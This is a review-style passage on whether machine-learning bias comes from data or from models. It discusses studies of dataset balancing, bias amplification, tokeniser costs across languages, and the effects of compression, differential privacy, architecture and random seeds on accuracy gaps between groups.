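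Wang and colleagues measured bias as "leakage", which is how well a small network, called the attacker, can guess a person's gender from labels alone. In COCO, for example, plates appear more often with women than with men, so the label "plate" is a clue. Dataset leakage is the attacker's success rate on new examples when it is trained on the correct labels. Model leakage is the success rate of another attacker trained on the outputs of a model that has learned to recognise the objects or activities. Both attackers worked with equal numbers of men and women, so blind guessing would score 50 percent.

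Models make mistakes, and random mistakes in a set of labels make gender harder to predict from them. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues therefore changed correct labels at random until the set was as inaccurate as the model's predictions, then measured leakage again. They defined bias amplification as the model's leakage minus the leakage of these corrupted labels, which represent the predictions of a model that makes as many mistakes as the real one, but at random.

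The researchers balanced the data by discarding pictures until each label occurred equally often with men and with women. This was easy in imSitu, where each picture has one label. In COCO, removing a picture to balance one object can unbalance another, so they worked through the objects one at a time until no object appeared more than 8 percent more often with one gender than with the other. Both balanced sets also had as many men as women.

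| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from correct labels (%) | 67.72 | 53.15 | 68.26 | 53.99 |
| Gender guessed from the model's outputs (%) | 70.46 | 63.22 | 76.93 | 74.83 |
| Gender guessed from randomly corrupted labels (%) | 60.53 | 52.85 | 56.46 | 53.20 |
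| Amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| Accuracy of the model (F1 score) | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but amplification hardly changed. The attacker's success with the model's outputs still fell by 7 points on COCO, about as much as the baseline did, but by only 2 points on imSitu.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, balancing discarded 73 percent of the COCO pictures and 40 percent of the imSitu ones, and the models became less accurate, so the balanced models differ from the originals in more than balance. Training on an unbalanced set of the same size would separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having less data. Second, the attackers received a model's predictions as graded scores for every label, but the correct labels only as yes or no. Graded scores contain more information,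 since a score of 40 percent for "handbag" is a clue even when the model's final answer is no. Some of the measured amplification may come from this difference in format. The difference affects the balanced and unbalanced models alike, so it casts more doubt on the size of the amplification than on the finding that balancing left it unchanged.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many unlabelled features in pictures that correlate with gender. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but unlabelled children often appear in the cooking scenes. A model can then treat a child as evidence of cooking. Children appear more often with women across the whole collection, so the model will predict cooking for too many women.

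They also trained a second network to predict gender from the model's internal features, and changed the model's objective to penalise it whenever that network succeeded. On the original data, this cut amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 on COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 on imSitu, and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Changing the objective alone therefore reduced amplification far more than balancing the data had. Doing both reduced it to 2.51 on COCO and 4.64 on imSitu.

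### Features that nobody labelled

An objection to this explanation is that if children appear more often with women, the "balanced" data are still unbalanced and may still cause the bias.

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, show how far such differences extend. They trained networks to guess the gender of the people in COCO and another collection, OpenImages, after removing parts of each picture. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network rates a random picture of a woman as more likely to show a woman than a random picture of a man. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent.

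With the whole picture, the score on COCO was 93.4 percent. With a rectangle covering the person, it was still 70.8. A list of the objects in the picture gave 75.4, and the size and position of the rectangle alone gave 58.0. The picture's average amounts of red, green and blue alone also gave 58.0, probably because many of the men are on grassy sports fields while many of the women appear in close-up. The occlusion experiments gave similar results when Meister and colleagues equalised the numbers of men and women.

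The objection is therefore right that the data were still skewed. Equalising the labelled objects leaves gender differences in almost everything else, including features nobody would think to label, so Wang and colleagues' experiment cannot show that bias arises without skewed data. But Meister and colleagues show only that these differences exist, and do not claim that a model trained to recognise objects uses them.

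They also examined a version of Wang and colleagues' adversarial method that blanks out parts of the picture, and found that 76.8 percent of the pixels it removed were background. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the idea that clues to gender are everywhere. The average person in COCO fills less than a fifth of the picture, so removing pixels at random would also remove mostly background.

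Any collection of real photographs will contain some unlabelled difference between groups, so every failure of balancing can still be blamed on the data, and no experiment on such photographs could refute that explanation. Blaming the data also does not explain why a model relies on children to detect cooking when pans and stoves are better evidence. The link between children and cooking is a spurious correlation in the data, but how heavily the model relies on it depends on training. To separate the effects of data and training, researchers need groups whose differences they control.

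### Artificial groups

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, made such groups by inverting the colours of some images, as in a photographic negative. They trained networks to sort the images into two classes and varied how strongly inversion was linked to class. The networks generally exaggerated a partial link. When there was no link, Hall and colleagues found no amplification, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues.

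The contradiction comes from the definitions. For each group and class, Hall and colleagues compare how often the model predicts the class with how often that class is the true label. They count the difference as amplification if it goes in the same direction as the link between group and class in the data. Suppose half the inverted images and half the normal ones belong to the positive class, but a model predicts "positive" for 70 percent of inverted images and 30 percent of normal ones. Because the data contain no link, there is no direction to match, and the formula adds the four differences (+20, −20, −20 and +20) to get zero. If the true rates were 51 and 49 percent, the same predictions would count as 19 points of amplification.

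When there is exactly no link, then, this measure is zero whatever the model predicts, but Wang and colleagues' attacker would immediately detect the model in this example. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, a network would probably have gained little by using inversion when it was uninformative, but their measure could not have detected a network that did.

Their results for partial links are more informative. Inversion is easier to recognise than what a picture shows, and networks relied on it most early in training, when amplification was highest. When the network instead had to detect inversion and the groups depended on what the picture showed, early training weakened the link. In another experiment, the researchers blended two pictures, one determining the class and the other the group. The model's predictions weakened the same correlation in the data when the class picture was more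 visible and strengthened it when the group picture was more visible. The strength of the correlation in the data is therefore not enough to predict how biased the model will be. Amplification also fell when the training set was very small, which is another reason to be careful with Wang and colleagues' comparison between large and small sets.

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, examined whether a model widens the gap in accuracy between two groups when neither group is linked to a label. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and rely on them, which is called simplicity bias. If one group is simpler to classify, a network trained on both might favour that group even when the groups are the same size.

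Bell and Sagun built their groups from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. In one task, the easy group consisted of flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group consisted of medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network had to sort the flowers and medium-sized mammals into one class and everything else into the other. Both groups had the same number of pictures and the same label rates. Bell and Sagun's amplification factor is the accuracy gap in a shared network divided by the gap between separate ones. Subramonian and colleagues later used the same ratio.

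Across 30 such tasks, the amplification factor was 1.19 (±0.12) for ResNet-18, a standard image network, and 0.84 (±0.04) for LeNet, a much simpler network from the 1990s. If separate training left a gap of 10 points, the shared ResNet-18 would have a gap of about 12 and the shared LeNet about 8. LeNet's overall accuracy was poor, however, so the smaller gap does not make it the better choice. Bell and Sagun suggest that the simple models may have learned too little to do well on either group.

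Making ResNet-18 wider, with more features in each layer, brought the factor down almost to 1. During training the factor rose to about 1.2 early on and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early could leave a larger gap. Penalising sharp changes in the network's output brought the factor below 1, while the usual penalty on large weights had almost no effect.

This design answers the objection about hidden features better than Wang and colleagues' does, because the baseline already includes problems in one group's own data, such as blurrier pictures. Any extra gap comes from training one network on both groups. The ridge regression theory later showed, for a simpler model, that such a gap can occur even when the groups are perfectly balanced. The artificial tasks add a complication, because a network that has learned to put medium-sized mammals in one class must put aquatic mammals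 in the other, and the two can look alike. The groups in a real task would usually have more in common and fewer conflicts of this kind.

Bell and Sagun therefore repeated the experiment on two real collections. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate people's ages from FairFace, a set of face photographs, using the same number of pictures and the same distribution of ages for each race, as judged by annotators. The network was worse on faces annotated as Black than on those of most other groups, and in all but one comparison the gap was larger than separate training would predict. For faces annotated as white, the gaps were always smaller than predicted.

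The second collection, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects from families with different incomes. The network's accuracy was lower for the poorest quarter of households than for most of the others. When the groups shared a network, this gap widened, while the gaps between the richest quarter and the two middle ones narrowed slightly. These results are weaker evidence than those from FairFace. Bell and Sagun equalised the number of pictures from each income group but had too few to equalise the labels. They also used features from a network already trained on ImageNet, which has a large share of American pictures, so some of that skew probably remained.

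They then tried to reduce the gaps on FairFace by adding all the spare pictures annotated as Black, about 1.6 times as many as for each other group. This narrowed the gap with every other group, even though the data were now deliberately unbalanced. Showing the model the existing pictures twice as often also helped, but less. Changing the data can therefore reduce a bias that comes partly from the model, just as extra examples from group 2 moved the slope in the two-group example. So when new data fix a bias, this does not prove that the old data caused it.

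### Balancing larger collections

These experiments used small networks and at most tens of thousands of pictures. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested balancing on a scale closer to that of current systems. The study covered more than 150 CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, each trained on a billion image–text pairs. CLIP-style models are often components of larger systems, so a bias in one can spread to those systems.

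They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a tendency to favour one gender when the picture gives no reason to, for example by rating "man" as a better description than "woman" of pictures that mostly contain no people. Association bias links a gender to particular occupations. To reduce both, they removed about 10 percent of the pairs, chosen so that the remaining data had a target share of each gender and no correlation between gender and occupation. Because they removed so little, their comparison avoids most of the data loss that complicates the COCO result.

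Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the data the model had seen last, so balancing the data in only the final 10 percent of training had a large effect. Association bias changed gradually with the amount of balanced data, whether that data came early or late in training.

The researchers also tried to deal with hidden features. A model might still link pilots to men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. The researchers asked a language model to list such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase", and removed their correlations with gender too. This further reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because no selection of pairs could satisfy so many conditions at once. Labelling and balancing more features, as Wang and colleagues' explanation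 suggests, therefore has limits.

In a final test, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a newer kind of model, SigLIP, on 10 billion examples. They showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. Without balancing, the model chose one gender 38.8 points more often than the other for the occupation with the largest gap on FairFace pictures, roughly a 69–31 split. With balancing, the largest gap was 29.9 points, or 65–35. On two other collections, it fell from 38.2 to 33.7 and from 28.4 to 20.5. Balancing did not make the model less accurate, and slightly improved its results on standard tests. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient".

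That conclusion supports the 2018 finding on much larger models, although it rests on a different measure. It also faces the same objection about hidden features, and a further problem is that software had inferred the gender and occupation labels. There is less evidence for language models. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, describes the open problem of choosing what share of women training data should contain so that a model's outputs match official employment statistics. Using the target share itself is not enough, and no existing training method solves the problem. The paper also notes a lack of studies measuring how data imbalances turn into bias across all the stages of training.

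### When balance matters

Some recent work tries to predict when balancing will help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that had already learned a task and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on datasets of a fixed size. They varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 and measured accuracy on each group.

The effects varied widely. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. A skin lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when it was trained on no images from that source. The usual explanations did not reliably predict which groups would benefit. Groups that were rare in the original training data, or on which the original model did badly, often gained nothing from a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

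A better predictor was how differently the model encoded the groups. Alloula and colleagues compared the model's final-layer representations of images with the same correct label but from different groups. Their measure of separation, ε, is the largest difference between the proportions of each group's images that fall in any one region of the representation space. If ε is zero, the groups' representations have the same distribution.

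They prove that changing the groups' shares and retraining only the final layer cannot change a group's accuracy by more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The proof is short when both groups have the same label rates, because any final layer's accuracy on each group is then within ε of its overall accuracy. Replacing one final layer with another can therefore change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it changes overall accuracy.

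With an ε of 0.01, balancing could make a difference of at most 2 points beyond any overall change. The measured values of ε were much larger. In one test, a network had to tell whether handwritten digits, coloured red or green, were odd or even. The separation was 0.17 between low and high digits and about half that between colours, so the proof allows large changes in both cases. Accuracy fell sharply for whichever range of digits was scarce, but hardly depended on the mix of colours. The proof alone does not explain this contrast. The main evidence for the theory is that separation correlated with the effect of balancing across several datasets.

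The pattern also held for two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by type of scan or camera angle raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Alloula and colleagues also tested the causal claim by training a model to separate the groups less. This reduced the effect of balancing, as they had predicted, but the effect was already tiny.

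The study shows that a model's representation can determine whether changing the data has any effect. It does not show that balancing by gender or race is generally pointless, because the large models had learned their representations from other data. Better data at that earlier stage might have helped a group that fine-tuning cannot help.

*What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) tested fake-speech detectors trained on the same gender-balanced recordings in two different forms. When the input was a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's frequencies over time, balancing the data substantially changed the gender bias. When the input was the output of WavLM, a speech model already trained on a large body of unlabelled recordings, the bias persisted, including on kinds of fake speech absent from the detector's training data. According to the researchers, WavLM encodes the speaker's gender across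 its 768 features in a way that later training cannot remove. Since the recordings were identical, the form of the input made the difference. But the comparison does not separate the effect of WavLM's design from that of its own training data, so skewed data at that earlier stage could still be responsible.

In medical imaging, the answer can differ even between two characteristics of the same patients. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They built training sets with seven mixes of men and women and three mixes of ages, always with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. They tested every model on balanced data.

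The basic model did better on men when nearly all its training patients were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it did about equally well on both. Raumanns and colleagues conclude that sex bias comes mainly from imbalanced data. However, the model also did equally well on both sexes when 95 percent of its training patients were women. If the sex ratio in the training data were the only cause, the model should have done better on women in that case.

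For age, by contrast, the models were most accurate for patients aged 50 or under with every mix, even when they made up 5 percent of the data and those over 80 made up 35 percent. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to recognise on older skin. If so, the gap may not come from the model or the share of older patients. Bell and Sagun's comparison with separate models for each age group could show whether sharing a model makes the gap worse. The study is exploratory, with five runs for each mix and no significance tests, and the patterns were less clear on two outside collections. Balance may also matter less in a larger dataset. Raumanns and colleagues cite a commercial skin-cancer network, trained on over 150,000 images, mostly from male patients, that showed no significant difference between the sexes.

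Careful balancing can also work well. Bahiru (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained the same network on two fairly balanced face collections and found that it misclassified women more often than men. He then built BalancedFace, a collection that equalises the shares of 189 combinations of age, race and gender. Compared with training on the next-best collection, training on BalancedFace cut the largest racial gap in correct classifications by more than half, with little loss of accuracy. This is good evidence for collecting better data, and for balancing combinations of characteristics instead of one at a time. But the collections contain different photographs, so balance may not account for all of the improvement.

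### Four hundred programmers

The best evidence that biased predictions come mostly from unbalanced data is a randomised experiment from Columbia University. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of information found in a job application. About 80 percent of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer's program made predictions for 20,000 people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The real scores came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could check every prediction against an objective result.

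The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The control group received training data in which the selection of people was biased against women. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the experiment's registered plan, calls this a "dataset of convenience", the kind companies often use because it is easy to get. The second group received data that accurately represented the population. Balance here means matching the people in the test, rather than having equal group sizes or equal label rates. The third group received the biased data and a reminder that such data can cause bias. The fourth received both of these and a short, plain guide to correcting for biased samples. The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy within each group.

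To measure bias, Cowgill and colleagues compared the programs' predictions with people's real scores and gave the programs pairs of applicants who differed only in gender. They found that biased data caused most of the bias and that the engineers' own characteristics mattered much less. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's gave better results than averaging those of two men's programs.

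This result deserves a lot of weight, because random assignment meant that the groups of engineers differed systematically only in their treatment, and the sample was large. Few other studies of bias have both strengths. But the experiment compared data with programmers, not with objectives or architectures. Every engineer had the same outcome to predict, and the rewards, although they varied in size, always depended on overall accuracy. The experiment did not assign some engineers to minimise the error for the worse-off sex, or to use a different type of model. Engineers with different backgrounds may well choose the same standard methods, and any bias those methods share would not show up as a difference between programmers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that biased programs come from prejudiced programmers, but it provides little evidence about the choices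 that Hooker had in mind.

The size of the data effect also depends on the two datasets the researchers chose, because better data would have had less to correct if the selection bias had been milder. Engineers with representative data also worked longer and responded more to rewards, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to their setting.

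The third and fourth groups show what engineers can do without better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, even though their data had the same flaws as the control group's. But most engineers given the guide did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

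## Experiments that keep the data and change the model

The Columbia experiment varied the engineers' data and let them choose the method. Other researchers keep the training examples the same and change something about the model, such as how it encodes text, how many connections it has, how much noise goes into its training or which random numbers it starts from. Bias here usually means a difference in errors between groups. For text, it also means a difference in what people pay and in how much text a model can take in at once.

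### How text becomes tokens

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word takes several.

Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It counts every neighbouring pair in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If there is room for one more token, and the most frequent English pair occurs 900 times in the sample while the most frequent Khmer pair occurs 100 times, BPE adds the English pair. It does so even if English sentences already take few tokens and Khmer sentences take many. Like placing clinics to minimise everyone's total distance, BPE gives each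 language weight in proportion to its share of the sample.

Text in some languages also takes more bytes and tokens to represent than text in others. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for a Chinese character or for each consonant and vowel sign in Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" has a consonant and three such signs, so it takes 12 bytes. GPT-4's tokeniser splits it into nine tokens but uses one for the English word.

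Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. They compared 2,000 sentences that translators had put into 200 languages. A language's token premium is its token count divided by the English count for the same text. With GPT-4's tokeniser, the premium was 1.6 for Italian, 2.6 for Bulgarian, 3.0 for Arabic and 15 for Shan. Feeding the model raw bytes instead of tokens does not remove the difference, since Petrov and colleagues found that Shan needs almost four times as many bytes as English.

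These counts matter because companies charge by the token, longer inputs take longer to process, and a model can take in only so many tokens at once. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that summarising news articles with ChatGPT cost up to four times as much in Telugu or Amharic as in English. In most languages, ChatGPT did better when the request included a few solved examples, but its limit was then 4,096 tokens, and most of the Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one example. Ahia and colleagues suspect that examples would have helped in these languages too, but they could not test this, and examples did not help a second model, BLOOMZ, in any language. They also found that the languages with the highest costs and worst results tend to be spoken by people who can least afford the service.

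Models now accept far longer inputs, but the price difference remains. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured premiums for tokenisers in current use:

| Tokeniser | French | Chinese (simplified) | Hindi | Tahitian | Khmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 2.34 | 6.27 |
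| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 2.36 | 6.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 2.27 | 14.32 |

Part of each premium comes from translation. The French sentences had 18 percent more characters than the English ones, so French would need more tokens even if every token covered the same number of characters. But the same Khmer text needs 14 times as many tokens as English with one company's tokeniser and 2.4 times as many with another's, so the difference between those two ratios comes from the tokenisers.

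Agents, which work through a task in many steps, can widen the gap in cost if they resend the whole history at every step. Google charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once an input passes 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a French user passes that threshold at step 29 and an English user at step 41. Between those steps, each French step costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

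### Whether the tokeniser's data are to blame

A tokeniser has its own training data, and much of the premium could come from that data containing too little text in a language. Serval tested this with tokenisers trained on equal amounts of European Parliament proceedings, varying only the share of French. French needed about 1.82 times as many tokens as English when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when it was 25 percent French. Between 25 and 75 percent, French improved by only another 2.3 percent while English got 3.8 percent worse. For a language close to English, then, a modest amount of data removes most of the premium.

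For some languages, matching the training content doesn't equalise token counts. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenisers on the same content in languages with different scripts, and the token counts still differed at every vocabulary size they tried, from 5,000 to 50,000. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), Arnett, Chang and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenisers for 97 languages. Each tokeniser was trained on a single language, so no other language shared a vocabulary with English. Token counts still differed widely between languages, even though every language got 300 megabytes of text and the same training procedure.

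Some scripts use more bytes than others, so equal megabytes can hold different amounts of content. Adjusting the amounts for this had no detectable effect. For seven of the languages with the highest counts, Arnett and colleagues also trained tokenisers on translated text that matched the English in content. This changed the counts by only about 1 percent.

Two changes to the tokenizer's design reduced the differences between languages much more. BPE normally never joins letters across a space, so a sentence of 20 words needs at least 20 tokens. This limit affects languages more if they spread the same content over many short words. When Arnett and colleagues let tokens cross spaces, both the average token count and the differences between languages fell. The other change gave each language its own vocabulary size, chosen to reach a common token count. This cut the variance between languages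 to about 15 percent of what it had been. Making every vocabulary larger by the same amount had not reduced the variance significantly.

A tokeniser's design can therefore produce a gap between languages even when each has the same amount of text, because rules that suit English spacing and spelling fit other languages less well. The remaining differences depend partly on UTF-8 and partly on the length of each language's sentences, which no tokeniser can change.

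### Whether fairer tokenisers make better models

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister et al., 2025) changes the objective of BPE. At each step, the modified algorithm finds the language whose text the current vocabulary shortens least and joins that language's most frequent pair of adjacent tokens. This applies the rule of helping the worst-off group to text length. Across 30 languages, it reduced the Gini coefficient of token counts from 0.064 to 0.007, on a scale of inequality where 0 means all counts are equal. The total number of tokens did not increase.

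They then trained language models with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using either the ordinary tokeniser or a compromise that builds half its vocabulary each way. Across 22 languages, the compromise scored slightly higher in 14 and lower in 6, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The models were also weak. In Bengali, the model with the ordinary tokeniser scored 24.95 percent, about the same as the 25 percent expected from guessing, so a real improvement or loss in that language would have been hard to see.

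Some commercial tokenisers have improved. By Serval's count, French needs 1.45 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser of Anthropic's current Claude models, down from about 1.57 with the older Haiku 4.5's. But the median language in Serval's comparison still needs between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokeniser. Serval's company built a tokeniser for French that uses 11.5 percent fewer tokens than Mistral's on French but 30 to 38 percent more on Spanish and German, because a fixed-size vocabulary that makes more room for one language has less for others.

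Equal token counts make a service cost the same across languages, but it may still work better in some than in others. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers, to isolate the tokeniser's effect on quality. The models had the same architecture, starting values and mixture of text in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, later tested these models on a wider set of tasks. The best and worst tokenisers were 3.4 to 8.0 points apart, depending on the language.

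Altıntaş and colleagues were mainly interested in how imperfect writing affects models. They asked simple questions, then repeated them with typing errors, missing spaces and similar faults. For example, a missing space in the Turkish for "number of days", *gün sayısı*, makes Llama's tokeniser split the phrase into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*. Such faults reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 15 percent in English and 21 percent in the other languages.

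The faults differed between languages, so the average gap may partly reflect harder questions in Turkish or Farsi. But all 14 models were tested on the same questions, and the gap still varied with the tokeniser. With the tokeniser from BLOOM, a multilingual model, accuracy fell by 18 percent both in English and in the other languages. With XGLM's, it fell by 12 percent in English and 22 percent in the other languages. TokenMonster, whose small vocabulary was built only from English text, had the smallest overall drop in accuracy, although its accuracy on clean questions was lower.

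The 14 models saw different amounts of text, because each trained on the same number of tokens and some tokenisers make longer tokens. The amount ranged from about 100 gigabytes for a tokeniser that works byte by byte to 471 for Gemma 2's. A check on four models trained on equal amounts of text suggested that the amount of text affects accuracy on clean questions but does not explain the differences in robustness. The models also ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary adds parameters.

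Developers would benefit from knowing in advance which tokeniser will work well for a language. Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 measures of tokeniser quality, including how few tokens a text needs, on 159 models in nine languages. None reliably predicted a model's accuracy, and none explained more than 1.5 percent of the variance beyond what model size already explained. Meister (2026) reports more hopeful results in *TokEval*, where some measures had correlations of up to 0.80 with how well a model predicts text. Both results can be right, because Meister's strongest correlations are with predicting text, whereas Lopardo and colleagues looked mostly at answers to test questions and across several families of models.

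In an experiment that Meister recounts, Rust and colleagues (2021) replaced a multilingual tokeniser with one made for a single language. This improved results in nearly all tasks and languages, and the effect was about as large as that of the language's share of the training text.

### Features inside the network

Bias can arise in the internal features that a network computes from tokens or pixels, as well as in the tokeniser. In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) built artificial data in which every input had several properties, some simple to compute and some complex. They trained networks to report all of them, so each property was equally useful. The networks learned all the properties equally well, yet their internal features represented simple properties, and properties learned earlier,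 much more strongly.

This creates a risk of bias between groups only when somebody reuses the features, because the original networks' answers were right either way. Suppose a simple property moves one internal feature by 3 units and a complex property moves another by 1. To produce one unit of output, a new final layer needs a weight of 1/3 on the first feature or a weight of 1 on the second. The usual penalty on squared weights is therefore nine times as large for the complex property. A picture agency that trained its "doctor" tag on these features would get a model that favours whatever properties were simple for the old network, even if nothing in the agency's own photographs justified it.

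The result also makes a model's internals harder to interpret. Alloula and colleagues had found that the separation between groups in a model's representation predicts whether balancing will help, but the degree of separation need not match how much the model uses the difference.

### Compression

Developers often shrink a trained model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. Pruning removes connections or whole neurons, and quantisation stores each number with fewer digits. Both can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

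In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked at which pictures account for the small loss of accuracy caused by pruning. Networks trained separately on the same data differ a little even without pruning, so they trained 30 at each level of pruning and looked for pictures on which the most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. The damage was concentrated in a small set of unusual or unclear pictures, and it affected some classes much more than others. Hooker and colleagues followed this with *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), in which they pruned networks that decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond men make up less than 1 percent of the training pictures. Pruning raised error rates disproportionately for groups that seldom appeared with the blond label.

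Language models show a similar pattern between languages. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) found that quantisation did most harm in languages with non-Latin scripts. Automatic tests understated the harm. In Japanese, performance fell by an average of 1.7 percent on these tests, but by 16 percent when people judged answers to realistic requests.

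Compression can help as well as harm models for smaller languages. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, pruned translation models for languages including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. Pruning left translations of common kinds of sentence largely intact and made those of rare kinds worse, but it improved translations of text very unlike the training data. A pruned model has less capacity to memorise, which can be an advantage when the training set is small and unrepresentative.

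### Noise for privacy

A model can reveal details of the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this with a mathematical guarantee that the trained model will be nearly the same whether or not any one person's record was included. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a set of small adjustments that would reduce the error on that example, and training applies the average of these gradients to the network. The usual private method first shrinks any gradient above a set size, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise.

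*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) compared models trained with and without differential privacy. Differential privacy reduced accuracy most for groups and classes that were rare in the data. A model that classified gender from faces was already less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and training with differential privacy made the gap larger.

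Clipping explains a good part of this. A batch of 100 examples might contain 98 from a group that the network already handles well and 2 from one that it doesn't. If the 98 each have a gradient of size 0.5 and the 2 each have a gradient of size 5, because their errors are large, the rare group supplies 10 units out of 59, or 17 percent of the total. Clipping each gradient to a maximum size of 1 reduces that share to 2 units out of 51, or 4 percent. The noise does further harm because the signal from two examples is weak and hard to distinguish from it.

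The photographs stay the same in this experiment, so the privacy method clearly enlarges the gap. But it does so by reducing the influence of rare or difficult examples, and better data would help here too. The same is true of most of the compression findings. In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) varied the imbalance and found that even a small one, with a loose privacy guarantee, could cause unequal harm. Rarity may not be the only cause, because complex groups can suffer too. A test with equally common groups of known difficulty, like the ones Bell and Sagun built, would show how much rarity and complexity each contribute.

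### Architecture and random seeds

LeCun said in 2020 that choosing one standard type of network over another would not make a system biased towards particular people. Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023) tested something close to that claim on face recognition in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*. They trained many existing architectures on the same two collections of celebrity faces and found that the gap in errors between men and women varied considerably between architectures. The most accurate networks did not always have the smallest gaps. They then used a program to search new combinations of architecture and training settings for networks with both low error and a small gap. The best networks it found beat the existing architectures and earlier methods of reducing bias on both measures.

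The experiment by Dooley and colleagues supports the claim that, on these faces, the architecture and settings change the size of the gap. It does not establish their broader conclusion that biases are inherent in architectures, because every network was trained on skewed collections and the results do not show what any architecture would do with evenly matched groups. The search also selected for a small gap, which ordinary developers do not do. LeCun's remark still holds in the sense that nobody has found an architecture that works better for one sex whatever the data, but that does not help people for whom the standard choice works badly.

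Even the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples, can affect gaps between groups. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that these gaps vary a lot from one training run to the next, mainly because results for rare groups are unstable. The order of the data mattered most, and changing it for a single pass through the examples was enough to shift accuracy between groups with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

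This variation is noise in one sense, since the seed is unrelated to any group of people. Researchers usually average it away, and *Position* points out that doing so is a decision about what needs explaining. Averaging is right for a study of what causes bias, because a difference between two designs can easily be due to luck if each is run only once. But a company releases a model from a single run, so its customers are subject to whatever gap that run produced.

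### Less biased networks inside ordinary ones

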